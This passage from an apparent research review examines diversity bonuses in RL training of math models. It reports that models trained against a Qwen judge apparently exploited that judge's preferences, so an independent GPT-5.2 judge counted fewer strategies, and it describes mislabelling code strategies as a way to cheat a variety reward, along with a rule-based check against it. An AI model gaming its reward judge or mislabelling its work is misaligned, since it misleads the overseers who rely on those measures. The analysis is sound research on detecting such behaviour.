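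- √(3/(n + 2)), a smoothed version that varies less with cluster size
- 1/n, which falls fastest

After training, the Qwen judge and GPT-5.2 both measured the expected number of strategies among 16 correct solutions. GPT-5.2 was not used in training.

| | Pass@1 on olympiad problems | Strategies, Qwen judge | Strategies, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.2% | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Plain GRPO | 27.8% | 1.70 | 1.79 |
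| Bonus 1/√n | 29.7% | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Smoothed bonus | 29.4% | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Bonus 1/n | 29.5% | 1.71 | 1.49 |

With the 1/√n bonus, the number of strategies fell by 18% from the base model when measured with the Qwen judge, but by 38% when measured with GPT-5.2. By the GPT-5.2 measure, all three models trained with a bonus ended with fewer strategies than the model trained with plain GRPO, which had no incentive for variety.

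Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to satisfy the Qwen judge's particular preferences instead of using more strategies. Their best evidence is that GPT-5.2 counted more strategies than the Qwen judge did for the base model and the plain GRPO model, but fewer for every model trained against the Qwen judge. A fixed difference in strictness between the two judges can't explain this reversal.

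Still, the exploitation did little to raise even the Qwen judge's strategy counts, which were between 1.66 and 1.79 with the three bonuses and 1.70 with plain GRPO. The bonus seems to have changed how the Qwen judge assessed the solutions just enough to hide a decline that GPT-5.2 detected.

The decline is probably real, but the evidence for its size is weak. Over three runs, plain GRPO averaged 1.71 strategies with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the bonus models were two to three standard deviations lower. But Lee and colleagues report only one result per bonus, at one model size. Their published comparison with Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't include these three models. Including them would be useful because GPT-5.2 also counted fewer strategies than Claude Sonnet 5 for the DIVER-TD model.

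The way the bonus enters the reward may have made judge errors more harmful. Unlike the weights in *Rewarding the Rare*, a bonus still has an effect when all eight solutions are correct. Suppose they all share a strategy, but the judge wrongly isolates one. That solution then gets a slightly higher reward than the other seven. If training divides by the standard deviation, as in the formula above, the isolated solution gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38, however small the bonus is. The only correct solution in a group of eight would also get an advantage of 2.65.

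Li and colleagues leave out this division because it magnifies small, noisy differences in reward. On open-ended requests, leaving it out raised DARLING's average number of distinct responses from 3.35 to 5.49. They tested the change on math only with plain GRPO, where it made almost no difference, so it is unknown whether it would help with strategy rewards in math.

### What remains untested about clustering rules

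Lee and colleagues varied the formula that turns cluster size into a bonus, but in all three cases the same judge sorted the solutions directly. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model would exploit complete linkage more than transitive closure, or whether either would do better than a judge that sorts whole sets. It also doesn't identify the features that the model exploited, so false splits are a plausible but unestablished explanation.

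A direct test would use one pairwise judge and compute three separate rewards from its judgments, using transitive closure, complete linkage, and the share of other solutions judged different. Each reward would need several training runs, and people or unrelated judges would have to count the strategies at the end. The amount of work may explain why nobody has run this test. Lee and colleagues trained for 100 steps with 128 problems per step, which takes at most 12,800 calls to a judge that sorts a whole group at once. A pairwise judge would need up to 28 calls per group, or up to 358,400 per run.

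### Fixed labels and mechanical checks

Where strategies come from a short fixed list, training can avoid both the clustering rule and some of the exploitation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, train a model to write programs for optimisation problems such as route planning. The model must declare one of three strategies: calling a standard solver, writing an exact algorithm, or searching heuristically. If a share p of the N successful programs uses a strategy, each of them earns a bonus proportional to

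−ln p / ln N.

With seven solver programs and one heuristic search, the heuristic gets 1 and the others 0.06.

The obvious way to cheat is to call the solver but label the program a heuristic search. To prevent this, a set of rules checks each label against the code, and a program whose label doesn't fit gets no variety bonus.

The method clusters programs within each strategy by running time and gives a second bonus for unusual ones. Running time can be measured, so no judge has to decide whether two programs match, but running time is only a rough sign of how a program works.

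Math solutions written in prose are harder to check this way. A rule could detect whether a solution takes a derivative, but not whether the derivative is its main idea or an extra check at the end.
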